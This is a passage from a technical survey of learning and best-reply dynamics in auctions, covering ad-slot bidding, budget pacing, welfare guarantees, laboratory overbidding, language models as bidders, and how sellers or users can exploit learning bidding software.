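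Much of this work studies best-reply dynamics, in which bidders switch to the bid that would do best against their rivals' latest bids. Such bidders can cycle forever even when only one item is for sale, as Samuelson showed with an example of two bidders who remember only the last round.

### Best replies that settle quickly

A guarantee at the limit is useful if bidders get there soon. Ben Mazziane, Mboulou Moutoubi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games*, study an auction that divides a resource, such as wireless bandwidth, in proportion to the bids. A bidder who bids z against rival bids totalling s receives a share z/(z + s) and pays z. If a share x is worth a × ln x to it, plus a constant, its best reply is

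(−s + √(s² + 4as))/2.

Suppose two bidders with a = 100 both start by bidding 1. If both best-reply in every round, their bids rise to about 10, 26, 40, 46 and 49, approaching the equilibrium bid of 50. Near the equilibrium, each round removes about two thirds of the remaining error. Best replies don't jump, because shares change smoothly with bids and a one-cent difference never decides who gets everything.

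Ben Mazziane and colleagues prove that simultaneous best replies converge at this kind of rate if the minimum allowed bid is high enough. In their simulations with 2 to 20 bidders, best replies converged within 6 to 15 rounds, while online gradient ascent took 19 to 1,811. The minimum bid in these simulations was 1, but with a = 100 for everyone, the theorem would have required about 12 to 16, so its condition is probably much stricter than necessary. When bidders used a mixture of learning rules, bids sometimes seemed not to converge, but average utilities stayed close to equilibrium levels.

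### Advertising slots

In generalized second-price auctions for advertising slots, an advertiser's own bid doesn't set its price, so a whole range of bids may be best replies. Cary, Das and colleagues (2007), in *Greedy Bidding Strategies for Keyword Auctions*, study a rule called balanced bidding. The advertiser picks the slot s that would be most profitable against its rivals' latest bids. It then chooses the bid b at which it would be equally happy with the next slot up at a price of b:

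clicks in slot s × (v − price of s) = clicks in slot s − 1 × (v − b).

This raises the price the advertiser above pays, but the bid stays low enough that the bidder would not regret ending up in the higher slot. A bidder who targets the top slot bids halfway between its value and the highest rival bid. Only one set of bids stays the same when every bidder follows this rule. It is a Nash equilibrium with the same payments as the truthful extension of Vickrey's auction.

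With two slots, balanced bidders always reach this equilibrium. With three, they may not if they all update at once. Cary and colleagues give an example in which the slots' clicks are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1 and four advertisers repeat these bids forever:

| Value per click | Bid in odd rounds | Bid in even rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 161 | 130.5 | 145.5 |
| 160 | 130 | 145.25 |
| 159 | 129.5 | 144.75 |
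| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The three leading advertisers all aim for the top slot after an odd round, when it looks cheap, and for the bottom slot after an even round, when the top slot looks expensive. The bids are always in the same order as the values, so every round is fully efficient. But revenue alternates between 749 and about 825 if the slots bring 3, 2 and 1 clicks, compared with 778 in equilibrium.

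Balanced bidding converges with probability 1 for any number of slots if one randomly chosen advertiser updates at a time, but it can cycle if advertisers take turns in a fixed order. Simultaneous updates always converge under a restricted version of the rule, in which advertisers target only their current slot or a lower one. Other best replies do worse, since bids almost never have a resting point if advertisers always make the highest bid that wins their target slot, to raise a competitor's price, or always make the lowest.

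Cary, Das and colleagues (2014) report in *Convergence of Position Auctions under Myopic Best-Response Dynamics* that bidding also converges when click rates depend on how consumers search, and that the entry of low-quality advertisers does not slow convergence.

### Taking turns in simultaneous auctions

Simultaneous second-price auctions are harder. In *Best-Response Dynamics in Combinatorial Auctions with Item Bidding*, Dütting and Kesselheim (2018) let bidders take turns in a fixed order, each choosing a best response to the others' current bids. Christodoulou, Kovács and Schapira had shown that a natural version of this process always converges for XOS values (those given by lists of item values, also called fractionally subadditive), but may need exponentially many steps. With subadditive values it may never converge. Bids that settled would form a pure equilibrium, and Dütting and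 Kesselheim give an example with two bidders and 255 items that has no pure equilibrium in which both bidders avoid overbidding on the bundles they win.

Some best replies lead to bad outcomes even with a single item. Suppose the first of ten bidders has value 100 and the others have value 1. If each in turn outbids the last by one cent, a bidder with value 1 holds the item after nine of every ten steps until the price nears 1. A bidder with value 1 might also bid 101 while the price is still low, which is a best reply at the time but prevents the bidder with value 100 from ever winning at a profit.

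Dütting and Kesselheim exclude both kinds of behaviour by limiting the gap between a bidder's actual profit and its declared profit. The declared profit is the total of the bidder's bids on the items it wins minus the highest rival bids on those items. An update is α-aggressive if the declared profit is at least α times the best profit available. Underbidding by a cent violates this condition. The process is β-safe if no bidder's declared profit ever exceeds β times its actual profit, which rules out bidding 101.

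With XOS values, bidders can achieve α = β = 1. They bid the listed amounts on one bundle and 0 on the rest, as in the no-envy algorithm, but choose the bundle that is most profitable at current prices. These bids satisfy strong no overbidding, and the starting bids must satisfy it too.

### One third of maximum welfare at every step

Once each bidder has updated in this way, welfare stays at or above one third of the maximum. To prove this, let W be the maximum welfare, D₀ the sum of the highest bid on each item before a round of turns, and D₁ the same sum after the round.

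1. When a bidder updates, the total of the highest bids changes by exactly the change in that bidder's declared profit. The new declared profit equals the best profit available, and the old one was no more than the bidder was actually earning. So the total never falls, and D₁ ≥ D₀.
2. At its turn, each bidder could have bought the bundle it would get in the efficient allocation. Its declared profit is therefore at least the value of that bundle minus its price.
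3. The rival who set an item's price at that moment had either already moved, so that its bid was still there at the end of the round, or not yet moved, so that its bid was there at the start. The price was thus at most the sum of the item's highest bids at the start and the end. Adding up over all bidders, declared profits total at least W − D₀ − D₁.
4. Each declared profit is at most the amount by which the bidder raised the highest bids among those who had moved so far. These increases add up to D₁, so declared profits total at most D₁.
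5. Hence D₁ ≥ W − D₀ − D₁. Since D₀ ≤ D₁, it follows that D₁ ≥ W/3. Nobody overbids, so welfare is at least D₁.

Once every bidder has moved, the latest turns always form a complete round, so the argument applies at every later step. For other values of α and β, the guaranteed fraction is α/((1 + α + β)β).

The one-third bound is tight for this process. Suppose bidder 1 wants only item 1 and bidder 3 wants only item 3, each at a value of 1. Bidder 2 wants any one item, and values items 1, 2 and 3 at 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 respectively. At the start, bidder 2 is bidding 1.01 on item 1 and nobody else is bidding. Bidder 1 can't profitably win, so it stays out. Bidder 2 then moves to item 3 and bids 1.03, which shuts out bidder 3. Welfare is now 1.03 out of a possible 3.02. At its next turn, bidder 1 takes item 1, and welfare rises to 2.03. The bids then settle, so the worst case is temporary in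 this example and final welfare is about two thirds of the maximum.

### Subadditive values and the order of turns

With subadditive values, a bidder may be unable to bid the full value of a bundle through separate item bids without bidding more than some part of the bundle is worth. Bidders who never overbid can then be sure of declaring only 1/ln m of the best available profit, where m is the number of items. The welfare guarantee at every step falls to 1/(2 ln m + 1), or about 10% for 100 items. The guarantee for the long-run average is 1/(ln m + 2), or about 15% for 100 items.

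Choosing best replies more cleverly can't help much when the number of items, m, is very large. Dütting and Kesselheim construct auctions with two bidders in which welfare keeps falling to a fraction of order log log m/log m of the optimum under every best-reply process where no bidder's bids total more than that bidder's value for the whole set of items. The m = 2ᵏ − 1 items are together worth at least k to bidder 1, while no bundle is worth more than 4 to bidder 2. Bidder 1's bids are spread so thinly that some bundle is always cheap enough for bidder 2 to buy, and without that bundle the remaining items are worth at most log₂ k to bidder 1. Welfare is therefore at most 4 + log₂ k after each of bidder 2's turns. If bidders take turns in a fixed order, adding more bidders who compete for other items of little value keeps average welfare low too.

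Best-reply dynamics can therefore do worse than pure equilibria, which, when they exist, always achieve at least half of the maximum welfare with subadditive values. But the construction lowers welfare little at realistic sizes. It takes 65,535 items to lower welfare to half of the maximum, and more than 4 billion to lower it to 28%.

The order of turns can matter more. If a random bidder moves at each step, the guarantee for XOS values falls from one third of the maximum at every step to 10% in expectation. If someone hostile chooses the order, there is almost no guarantee. Suppose bidder 1 wants just one of ten items and values each at slightly more than 1, while each of ten other bidders wants only one item, a different one for each, and values it at 1. If bidder 1 moves before each of the others and always bids on the item that the next one wants, only bidder 1 wins anything useful, and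 welfare stays at about 10% of the maximum. Bidder 1 sometimes gains nothing by moving in this example, but Dütting and Kesselheim also construct one in which every move is a strict improvement and welfare stays low for exponentially many turns.

### Average welfare with random turns

Lucier (2009), in *Beyond Equilibria*, asks what a designer who can choose the auction's rules can achieve when bidders best-reply. He starts with the auction described earlier, which runs a greedy algorithm on only each bidder's highest bid and charges critical prices. When bidders have low regret and avoid dominated bids, this auction preserves almost all of the algorithm's welfare guarantee on average. Lucier conjectured that it also does well on average when a random bidder best-replies in each round, but he could prove this kind of result only for modified auctions.

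In one of these, no bidder may win more than s items, and a bid wins only if it exceeds the sum of all bids for overlapping bundles. When there are many more rounds than bidders, average welfare is, with high probability, at least about 1/(8(s + 1)) of the maximum, which is only about 4% for s = 2.

The proof requires little coordination among bidders. Consider the bundle that a bidder would receive in the efficient allocation. If rivals' bids for overlapping bundles total less than half of its value, the bidder's best reply is to bid at least half. A bidder who is bidding less will raise its bid when its turn comes and keep the new bid at least until its next turn. Since turns are random, the bidder spends at most about half of all rounds waiting to make this correction. In the other rounds, either its own bid or the total of the rival bids that block it is at least half the bundle's value,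 so the guarantee holds on average but not in every round.

For bundles of any size, Lucier's auction obtains a fraction of order 1/√m, close to the computational limit described earlier. With a small probability, the auction ignores all bids for the complete set of items. Otherwise, bidders would have no reason to bid on small bundles while someone's bid for everything looked unbeatable.

### Budgets and liquid welfare

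Online advertisers usually have a budget for many auctions together, and software spreads it over time by scaling down their bids. This is called pacing. Gaitonde, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions*, study a rule that Balseiro and Gur introduced. A bidder with budget B for T rounds has a target of B/T per round. It bids v/(1 + μ), and after each round it updates

new μ = μ + ε × (payment − B/T),

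keeping μ between 0 and some upper limit. For example, if the target is 0.1 and ε is 0.01, a payment of 0.6 raises μ by 0.005, and each round without a payment lowers it by 0.001. The bidder's μ thus holds steady if it wins one round in six at that price.

Ordinary welfare is a poor yardstick here, because a bidder with high values and a tiny budget can't outbid anyone for long. Gaitonde and colleagues use liquid welfare, which counts each bidder's winnings only up to its budget:

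liquid welfare = Σ over bidders of min(budget, total value won).

If a bidder with a budget of 10 wins impressions it values at 50, those impressions add 10 to liquid welfare. Without budgets, liquid welfare equals ordinary welfare.

If all bidders use this pacing rule, expected liquid welfare over T rounds is at least half of the maximum, minus an error of order n√(T log(nT)) for n bidders with values up to 1. With ten bidders and a million rounds, the error is about 0.04 per round, ignoring constants. The guarantee holds for first-price, second-price and generalized second-price auctions. Values may be correlated across bidders but must be drawn afresh each round. One half is also the best possible guarantee for pure equilibria of pacing in truthful auctions, so the worst-case guarantee is no weaker when bids never settle.

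The proof divides bidders into those who exhaust their budgets and those who don't. Bidders in the first group already contribute as much as they possibly can. For the others, consider a stretch of rounds in which μ stays above 0. It starts and ends near 0, so its rises and falls cancel, and spending over the stretch is about on target. A bidder who underspends overall must therefore have had μ = 0 in many rounds, and in those it bid its full value. If it still failed to win what it should have, someone else paid at least as much as the item was worth to it. Adding up gives, apart from the error term,

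liquid welfare ≥ maximum − total payments.

No bidder pays more than its budget or the value of what it wins, so total payments are at most liquid welfare, which gives the guarantee of one half. The remaining difficulty is that a bidder might have μ = 0 in exactly the rounds when its values are unusually high. This is unlikely to happen often, because each μ is fixed before the new values are drawn.

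This proof could not assume low regret in place of the pacing rule, because Gaitonde and colleagues show that low regret alone does not guarantee any fraction of liquid welfare when bidders have budgets. In auctions without budgets, any low-regret algorithm is enough for a welfare guarantee.

### What pacing does for the individual bidder

An advertiser may care little about liquid welfare, so Gaitonde and colleagues also bound the advertiser's regret, measured against the fixed μ that spends the budget at the right rate. If values and rival bids come from the same distribution in every round, and mild smoothness conditions hold, regret over T rounds is at most on the order of T^(3/4). Ignoring constants, that is about 0.03 per round over a million rounds. Earlier work on second-price auctions gives a bound of order √T, or 0.001 per round.

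When rivals' bids change over time, no algorithm can guarantee low regret relative to the best fixed μ, because the bidder can't know whether to spend now or save its budget for later. Gaitonde and colleagues therefore compare the bidder with a sequence of multipliers that would make expected spending meet the target in each round. Regret against this sequence is at most of order √(P + 1) × T^(3/4), where P is the total movement of these multipliers over time. This benchmark is weaker because the sequence may earn less than some fixed μ.

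The per-round bound vanishes only if P grows more slowly than √T. When all bidders learn at the same speed, P has not been proven to grow that slowly, so it remains open whether every bidder can have vanishing regret at once. Simulations based on Bing auction data are encouraging, because regret against the best fixed μ grew more slowly than T^(3/5).

### When automated bidders cycle

Pacing may fail to settle. Afiouni and Kroer (2026), in *Convergence of Pacing Dynamics in Second-Price Auction Markets*, recount that best replies can cycle in second-price markets and that finding even a roughly approximate pacing equilibrium is PPAD-hard. The problem comes from advertisers who win by a wide margin. If such an advertiser has only one rival and that rival raises its bids by 10%, the advertiser's spending also rises by 10%. Cutting its own bids by 10% saves nothing, because it still wins the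 same auctions at the same prices. To spend less, it has to cut its bids until it starts losing auctions, which may in turn disrupt its rivals' budgets.

Afiouni and Kroer prove that best replies converge to a unique equilibrium if each bidder's spending responds more strongly to its own multiplier than to all its rivals' multipliers combined. Their main model treats the market as a continuum of small auctions. Pacing based on actual payments also converges if its steps shrink suitably and the condition holds for all relevant multipliers, not just where budgets are exhausted. Close competition makes the condition more likely to hold, because a rival who raises its bids then takes some auctions from the bidder as well as making others more expensive. In this model, the condition always holds for first-price auctions because a bidder's own bid sets its price, so best replies always converge.

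Bids can also cycle when advertisers with limited budgets try to earn the same return on every keyword. In *Dynamics of Bid Optimization in Online Advertisement Auctions*, Borgs, Chayes and colleagues show that this can happen in existing auctions, as observers had already noticed, and propose adding small random perturbations. The survey *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (2024) reports a proof of convergence for perturbed first-price auctions, but only numerical evidence for second-price ones. It also describes a sufficient condition, due to Liu and Shen, for bidders with both a budget and a minimum return to reach equilibrium in second-price auctions.

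The liquid welfare guarantee doesn't depend on such conditions. According to Gaitonde and colleagues, Lucier and several co-authors later extended the guarantee of one half to bidders who must also earn a minimum average return. Their result holds whether or not the bids settle, and it covers single-item auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays an amount between the top two bids.

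## Whether bidders behave as these concepts assume

Every guarantee so far rests on an assumption about bidders, and experiments can test most of these assumptions. The simplest test uses a second-price auction, where every bid other than the bidder's value is weakly dominated. An experimenter who assigns the values can therefore count the dominated bids.

### Overbidding in the laboratory

Levin, Kagel and Harstad (1987), in *Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values*, ran auctions in which a high value for one bidder made high values for the others more likely. Prices in their second-price auctions stayed above the level truthful bidding would have produced. The best strategy is the same in English auctions, where the price rises openly until one bidder is left, but there the results matched the theory after a brief period of learning.

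*Independent Private Value Auctions* (Kagel and Levin, 1993) examined individual bids. Business and economics students bid in groups of 5 or 10, and each student received a new random value between $0 and $28.30 every round. Each student started with $10, kept any profits, and saw everyone's bids and values after each round. Some groups played a third-price auction, an artificial format in which the highest bidder pays the third-highest bid.

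| Auction | Bidders | Below value | Within 5 cents of value | Above value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 5 | 92.1% | 7.5% | 0.4% |
| First-price | 10 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0% |
| Second-price | 5 | 5.7% | 27.0% | 67.2% |
| Second-price | 10 | 9.6% | 32.5% | 57.9% |
| Third-price | 5 | 4.2% | 6.1% | 89.8% |
| Third-price | 10 | 5.0% | 10.4% | 84.6% |

Bidding above one's value is dominated in a first-price auction, and the students almost never did it. Bidding below one's value is dominated in a third-price auction, and only about one bid in twenty was that low. But most bids in the second-price auction were dominated, usually because they were above the bidder's value.

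Experience helped only a little. With five bidders, students who had taken part in earlier auction experiments overbid 64% of the time, compared with 71% for newcomers. Only 2 of the 21 students in the second-price auctions finished with five or more truthful bids in a row, and the others did not learn to bid truthfully from losing money.

Kagel and Levin's explanation is that bidders rarely lose money by overbidding. A winning overbid loses money only if the second-highest bid is also above the winner's value. Winners lost money about a quarter of the time, so a student in a group of five lost money in only 5% of rounds. In an English auction, anyone who wins by staying in above their value is certain to lose money, and bidders soon stop doing it. Some earlier experiments reported that bidders learn to bid truthfully in second-price auctions, but those experiments did not allow bids above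 value.

The mistake also costs bidders little. On average, the students bid about $1.08 above their value, whether it was high or low. Suppose all five bidders in a group added this amount. The bidder with the highest value would still win, so no welfare would be lost, and the seller would earn $1.08 more. Each bidder would earn an average of about 73 cents per round, and could gain only about 2 cents by switching to truthful bidding while the others continued to overbid. Bidders can therefore make dominated bids in every round and still have regret of less than 3%. In practice, some students added more than others, so the item could go to the wrong bidder, but the welfare lost would then be at most the difference between the winner's markup and that of the bidder with the highest value.

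### Advertisers on Bing

Outside the laboratory, researchers don't know bidders' values, so they can't simply count dominated bids. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, instead ask which values would make an advertiser's bids consistent with low regret.

Suppose an advertiser's bids bring 10 clicks per hour for $8. A higher fixed bid would have brought 12 clicks for $12. If the advertiser doesn't regret missing those 2 extra clicks for $4, a click is worth at most $2 to it. A lower fixed bid would have brought 7 clicks for $3.50, saving $4.50 but losing 3 clicks, so a click must be worth at least $1.50. In general, regret of at most ε requires that, for every alternative bid,

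value per click × extra clicks ≤ extra cost + ε.

If no value satisfies all these conditions with ε = 0, the advertiser must have some regret. The method then finds the value for which regret is smallest relative to what the best fixed bid would have earned.

Nekipelov and colleagues applied this method to a week of data from nine Bing accounts in the same industry. They chose accounts that changed their bids often, sometimes several times an hour, and so probably used software. Each account bids separately on many listings (combinations of an ad and a keyword). For almost 30% of listings, the bids had practically no regret under some assumed value. For the others, the smallest possible regret was spread roughly evenly between 0 and 40%, so the average over all listings was about 14%. Nekipelov and colleagues interpret the listings with higher regret as ones where the bidder was still learning.

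Overbidding seems to be rare among these advertisers. Their bids averaged about 60% of the inferred value, and they appeared to overbid on only a very small number of listings, by small amounts. This supports the no-overbidding assumption better than the laboratory evidence does, but only indirectly. The method picks the value that makes the advertiser look most rational, so true regret can only be higher than the estimate. An advertiser who was overbidding might appear to have a higher value.

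*Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017) applied the same approach to real estate agents advertising in six markets on Zillow. The set of values and regret levels consistent with an agent's bids has sharp corners on Zillow but a smooth edge on Bing. The paper attributes the difference to the greater uncertainty Bing advertisers face, since click rates and user targeting vary from query to query.

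### Regret when the values are known

To measure regret directly, researchers have to assign the bidders' values themselves. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (Nisan and Noti, 2016) reports an experiment with 120 people in 24 groups of five. Each group bid for five advertising slots in 1,500 auctions, held once per second for 25 minutes, and players could change their bids at any time. A click was worth 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins, depending on the player. Half the groups used a generalized second-price auction and half used the extension of Vickrey's auction, in which truthful bidding is a dominant strategy. Some players knew their value and others had to work it out from their earnings.

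Regret fell over time in every version of the auction. In the second half of the session, it was between 10% and 20% of what the best fixed bids would have earned. But players with the highest value lost less than 6%, while those with the lowest lost more than 50%, largely because they overbid. Since values were assigned at random, the difference can't be due to the players' education or ability. Nisan and Noti suggest that players with low values were frustrated because rational bidding left them in the worst slots, so they kept trying to win better ones.

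This failure matters less for welfare than it might seem from the percentages. The welfare guarantees subtract bidders' total regret in coins, and players with low values had little to lose because the worst slots bring few clicks. The overbidding is a bigger problem for the theory, because the guarantees for generalized second-price auctions assume that nobody overbids.

Bids never settled, and players changed them more and more often as the session went on, even when truthful bidding was dominant and they knew their values. Welfare was nevertheless 80% to 90% of the way from its level under the worst possible ranking of the players to its level under the best. High welfare was easy to reach in this experiment, since with these values and click rates even the worst ranking achieves 72% of maximum welfare and a random one achieves 86%. Revenue was at least as high as equilibrium theory predicts.

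Nisan and Noti also used their data to check the method that Nekipelov and colleagues had applied to Bing. Its estimates of players' values were at least as accurate as those from methods that assume equilibrium, even in the auction where truthful bidding is dominant. All the methods gave poor estimates for players with low values. None of the 60 players in the generalized second-price auctions did better by varying their bids over time than they would have done with the best fixed bid.

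### Language models as bidders

Language models make different mistakes from people. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gave five models a value between 0 and 49 in auctions with three bidders, and told them to maximize expected profit. If we count second-price bids within 2% of value as truthful, 69% of the bids by OpenAI's GPT-4o were dominated, with about 56% too low and 13% too high. All of the errors by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash were underbids, while two thirds of those by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku were overbids. GPT-5-mini, a newer model that reasons at length before answering, made only one dominated bid in 87.

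*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) examined the short plans that models wrote before bidding. GPT-4o planned to bid below its value in 66% of first-price auctions, 68% of second-price auctions and 60% of third-price auctions. Its average bid was between 82% and 88% of its value in all three formats. It seems to have applied a rule of thumb that suits first-price auctions, regardless of how the price was set. Kagel and Levin's students, by contrast, mostly bid below their value in first-price auctions and above it in third-price auctions.

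Language models, like people, bid closer to value when the price rises during the auction. Google's Gemma 3 27B bid an average of $5.30 below value in a sealed-bid auction, but only $0.30 below when Zhu and colleagues showed it the current price on a clock and asked whether it would stay in. A fuller explanation of the rules, which laid out the possible outcomes of a bid, reduced the average size of the four older models' errors from $3.20 to $1.29. Asking them to think about their opponents' bids increased it to $3.93.

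Newer models have much less room for improvement. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini bid their exact value whatever the prompt. Claude Sonnet 5 did too under the standard description of the auction. But when the prompt described the same rule as a "price to win" set by the other bids, its bids differed from its value by $8.70 on average, mainly because it often worked out the equilibrium of a first-price auction instead. The same wording raised the average error of Gemini 2.5 Flash from $0.12 to $2.24. So a model that can prove truthful bidding is dominant may still make dominated bids if it misunderstands which auction it is in.

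There is less evidence on whether these models learn from repetition. GPT-4o did not bid noticeably better when Shah and colleagues showed it the results of earlier auctions. But *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) found that language models' regret per round often shrinks toward zero in repeated games and other online decision problems, provided they are shown what every action would have earned.

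### Q-learning and low prices

Other bidding software learns by trial and error and may never achieve low regret. Q-learning, a well-known example, keeps an estimate of the long-run payoff from each action. Its basic form updates only the estimate for the action it has just taken.

Banchio and Skrzypacz simulated Q-learning bidders in 2022. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) describes their first-price setting, in which two bidders with the same fixed value v compete repeatedly. Both would bid v in a Nash equilibrium, but the Q-learners end up colluding, which keeps the price below this competitive level. Aggarwal and colleagues report that the Q-learners converge to truthful bidding in second-price auctions.

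When mean-based bidders' play converges, by contrast, the price in a first-price auction ends close to the second-highest value, while a second-price auction can earn the seller much less. So a seller who knows only that bidders use learning software can't tell which format will earn more.

Aggarwal and colleagues say one of the main reasons for the collusion is how Q-learning updates its estimates. If both bidders happen to bid low, each sees that its low bid earns a good profit. Each bidder's estimate for a slightly higher bid may date from a time when the rival was bidding more, and it stays out of date until the bidder tries that bid again. A mean-based bidder who sees what every bid would have earned doesn't have this problem.

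### How a seller can exploit a mean-based buyer

Bidders might not want to follow a mean-based rule even if they could do so easily. Braverman and colleagues proved in 2018 that a seller who is free to design the rules can exploit such a buyer's reliance on past averages to collect almost the entire welfare as revenue.

For example, suppose a buyer's value is 1 or 2 with equal probability, drawn anew in each of 1,000 rounds. The best fixed price earns the seller about 1,000 in total, since the buyer always buys at a price of 1 and buys half the time at a price of 2. Now suppose the seller instead gives the item away for the first 800 rounds and then charges 10. For each value, the buyer tracks how much it would have earned by buying in every round so far, and it buys as long as that total is positive.

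- At value 2, the total is 1,600 after the free rounds. It then falls by 8 per round and reaches zero only in the last round, so the buyer keeps buying until the end.
- At value 1, the total is 800 after the free rounds. It then falls by 9 per round, so the buyer keeps buying for about 89 more rounds.

The seller earns about 1,000 from rounds when the buyer's value is 2 and 444 from rounds when it is 1, for a total of 1,444 out of a maximum welfare of 1,500. The buyer's losses in the last 200 rounds cancel its earlier gains, so it earns nothing overall. It also has no regret, because neither always buying nor never buying would have earned more at either value.

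This scheme works only if the buyer is willing to bid 10 for an item worth at most 2. A buyer that never bids above its value and never pays more than its bid can't lose money in any round, so it keeps what it gained from the free rounds. For this reason, Aggarwal and colleagues assume that bidders never overbid. They also consider only truthful auctions, in which a bidder who bids its value never pays more than that value.

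The buyer can also protect itself by learning differently. In the example, it would have done better at value 2 by copying what it did at value 1, which was to stop buying after about 889 rounds. Its total at value 2 was still 889 at that point. Suppose that the buyer has no regret about copying its behaviour at the lower value either. Let x₁ and x₂ be the shares of rounds in which it would buy at values 1 and 2, and p₁ and p₂ the average amounts it would pay per round. Then

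p₁ ≤ x₁ and 2x₂ − p₂ ≥ 2x₁ − p₁.

The first condition means it doesn't regret buying at value 1, and the second means it doesn't regret not copying this behaviour at value 2. Together they imply that p₁ + p₂ is at most 2x₂, and therefore at most 2. Since each value is equally likely, the seller earns at most 1 per round, no more than the best fixed price would earn.

### What to tell one's own bidding software

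Advertisers often report their value to software that then bids for them. Kolumbus and Nisan found that in a second-price auction, an advertiser can do better by misreporting that value to the software, even though truthful bidding is a dominant strategy in each round.

Suppose two users have values of 0.4 and 0.5, and their software uses multiplicative weights. If both report their true values, the first user loses almost every round. If the first user instead reports a value of 1, the auction goes the same way as the earlier one between Carol and Dan. The first user then wins almost every round at an average price of 0.27, gaining about 0.13 per round.

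A higher report lowers the price further, because the rival's software stops winning sooner. When the report is very high, the rival's bids remain spread almost evenly between 0 and the rival's reported value, so the price averages about half of that value. A user with value 0.4 can therefore profit by exaggerating against a rival who reports anything up to nearly 0.8. In the resulting equilibria between users, one exaggerates as much as possible and the other reports any value low enough for that exaggeration to be profitable.

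The user with value 0.5 may have no profitable response. To win against software that has been given a value of 1, this user would have to report a much higher value and would pay about 0.5 on average, which is all the item is worth to them. The item therefore stays with the user who values it less, and welfare is 80% of the maximum. This resembles the case where Dan bid 10 and Carol gave up. The software never bids above the value it is given, but a user can still overbid by reporting too high a value.

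In a first-price auction, two users do best to report their true values to their bidding software if both programs are mean-based and low-regret and their bids converge. The program given the higher value then wins at a price close to the lower value, so the users are in effect in a second-price auction with their reports as bids. If the other user reported 0.5, a user with value 0.4 who reported 1 would win at a price of about 0.5 and lose about 0.1 per round.

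This result does not extend to Kolumbus and Nisan's first-price auction for two advertising slots, described earlier. In that auction, the seller gets 33% of total welfare in the Nash equilibrium and 31% when users report their true values to the learning software. If the users choose their reports strategically, one exaggerates as much as possible, the other reports about 0.54 instead of the true value of 1, and the seller gets only 11%.

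The software with the low report then almost always bids close to 0 and takes the second slot almost free, so its user earns about 0.5 per round. The other software wins the top slot at an average price of about 0.17, and its user earns 0.83. Each user would rather be the one who exaggerates, but if both do it, both lose money. Kolumbus and Nisan calculated these figures from a bidding pattern that they observed in simulations but could not derive from theory. Further simulations with strategic reports agreed closely with the calculations.

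### Randomized auctions as a remedy

In the single-item second-price auction, users can gain by misreporting their values because the losing software stops learning. Aggarwal and colleagues' randomized auctions keep it learning. If the rival's software then learns to bid 0.5, a user who values the item at 0.4 but reports 1 has to pay 0.5 and would do better to report truthfully.

Aggarwal and colleagues show that the method can turn any truthful auction, not just a second-price one, into a randomized auction with almost the same winners and payments, in which mean-based bidders learn to bid truthfully. Roger Myerson proved in 1981 that when rational bidders' values come from the same well-behaved distribution, no auction earns more on average than a second-price auction with the right reserve price. But when bidders are learning and their values stay fixed, some randomized auctions earn strictly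 more over a long enough run, because the losing bidder learns to raise its bid.

Randomized auctions don't prevent users from arranging payments between their bidding software outside the auction. Kolumbus and colleagues show that in both first- and second-price auctions, at least one user gains by introducing such payments if nobody else is making them. In second-price auctions with any number of bidders whose values all differ, the users can reach an equilibrium in which they keep almost all of the welfare and the seller's revenue per round goes to zero.
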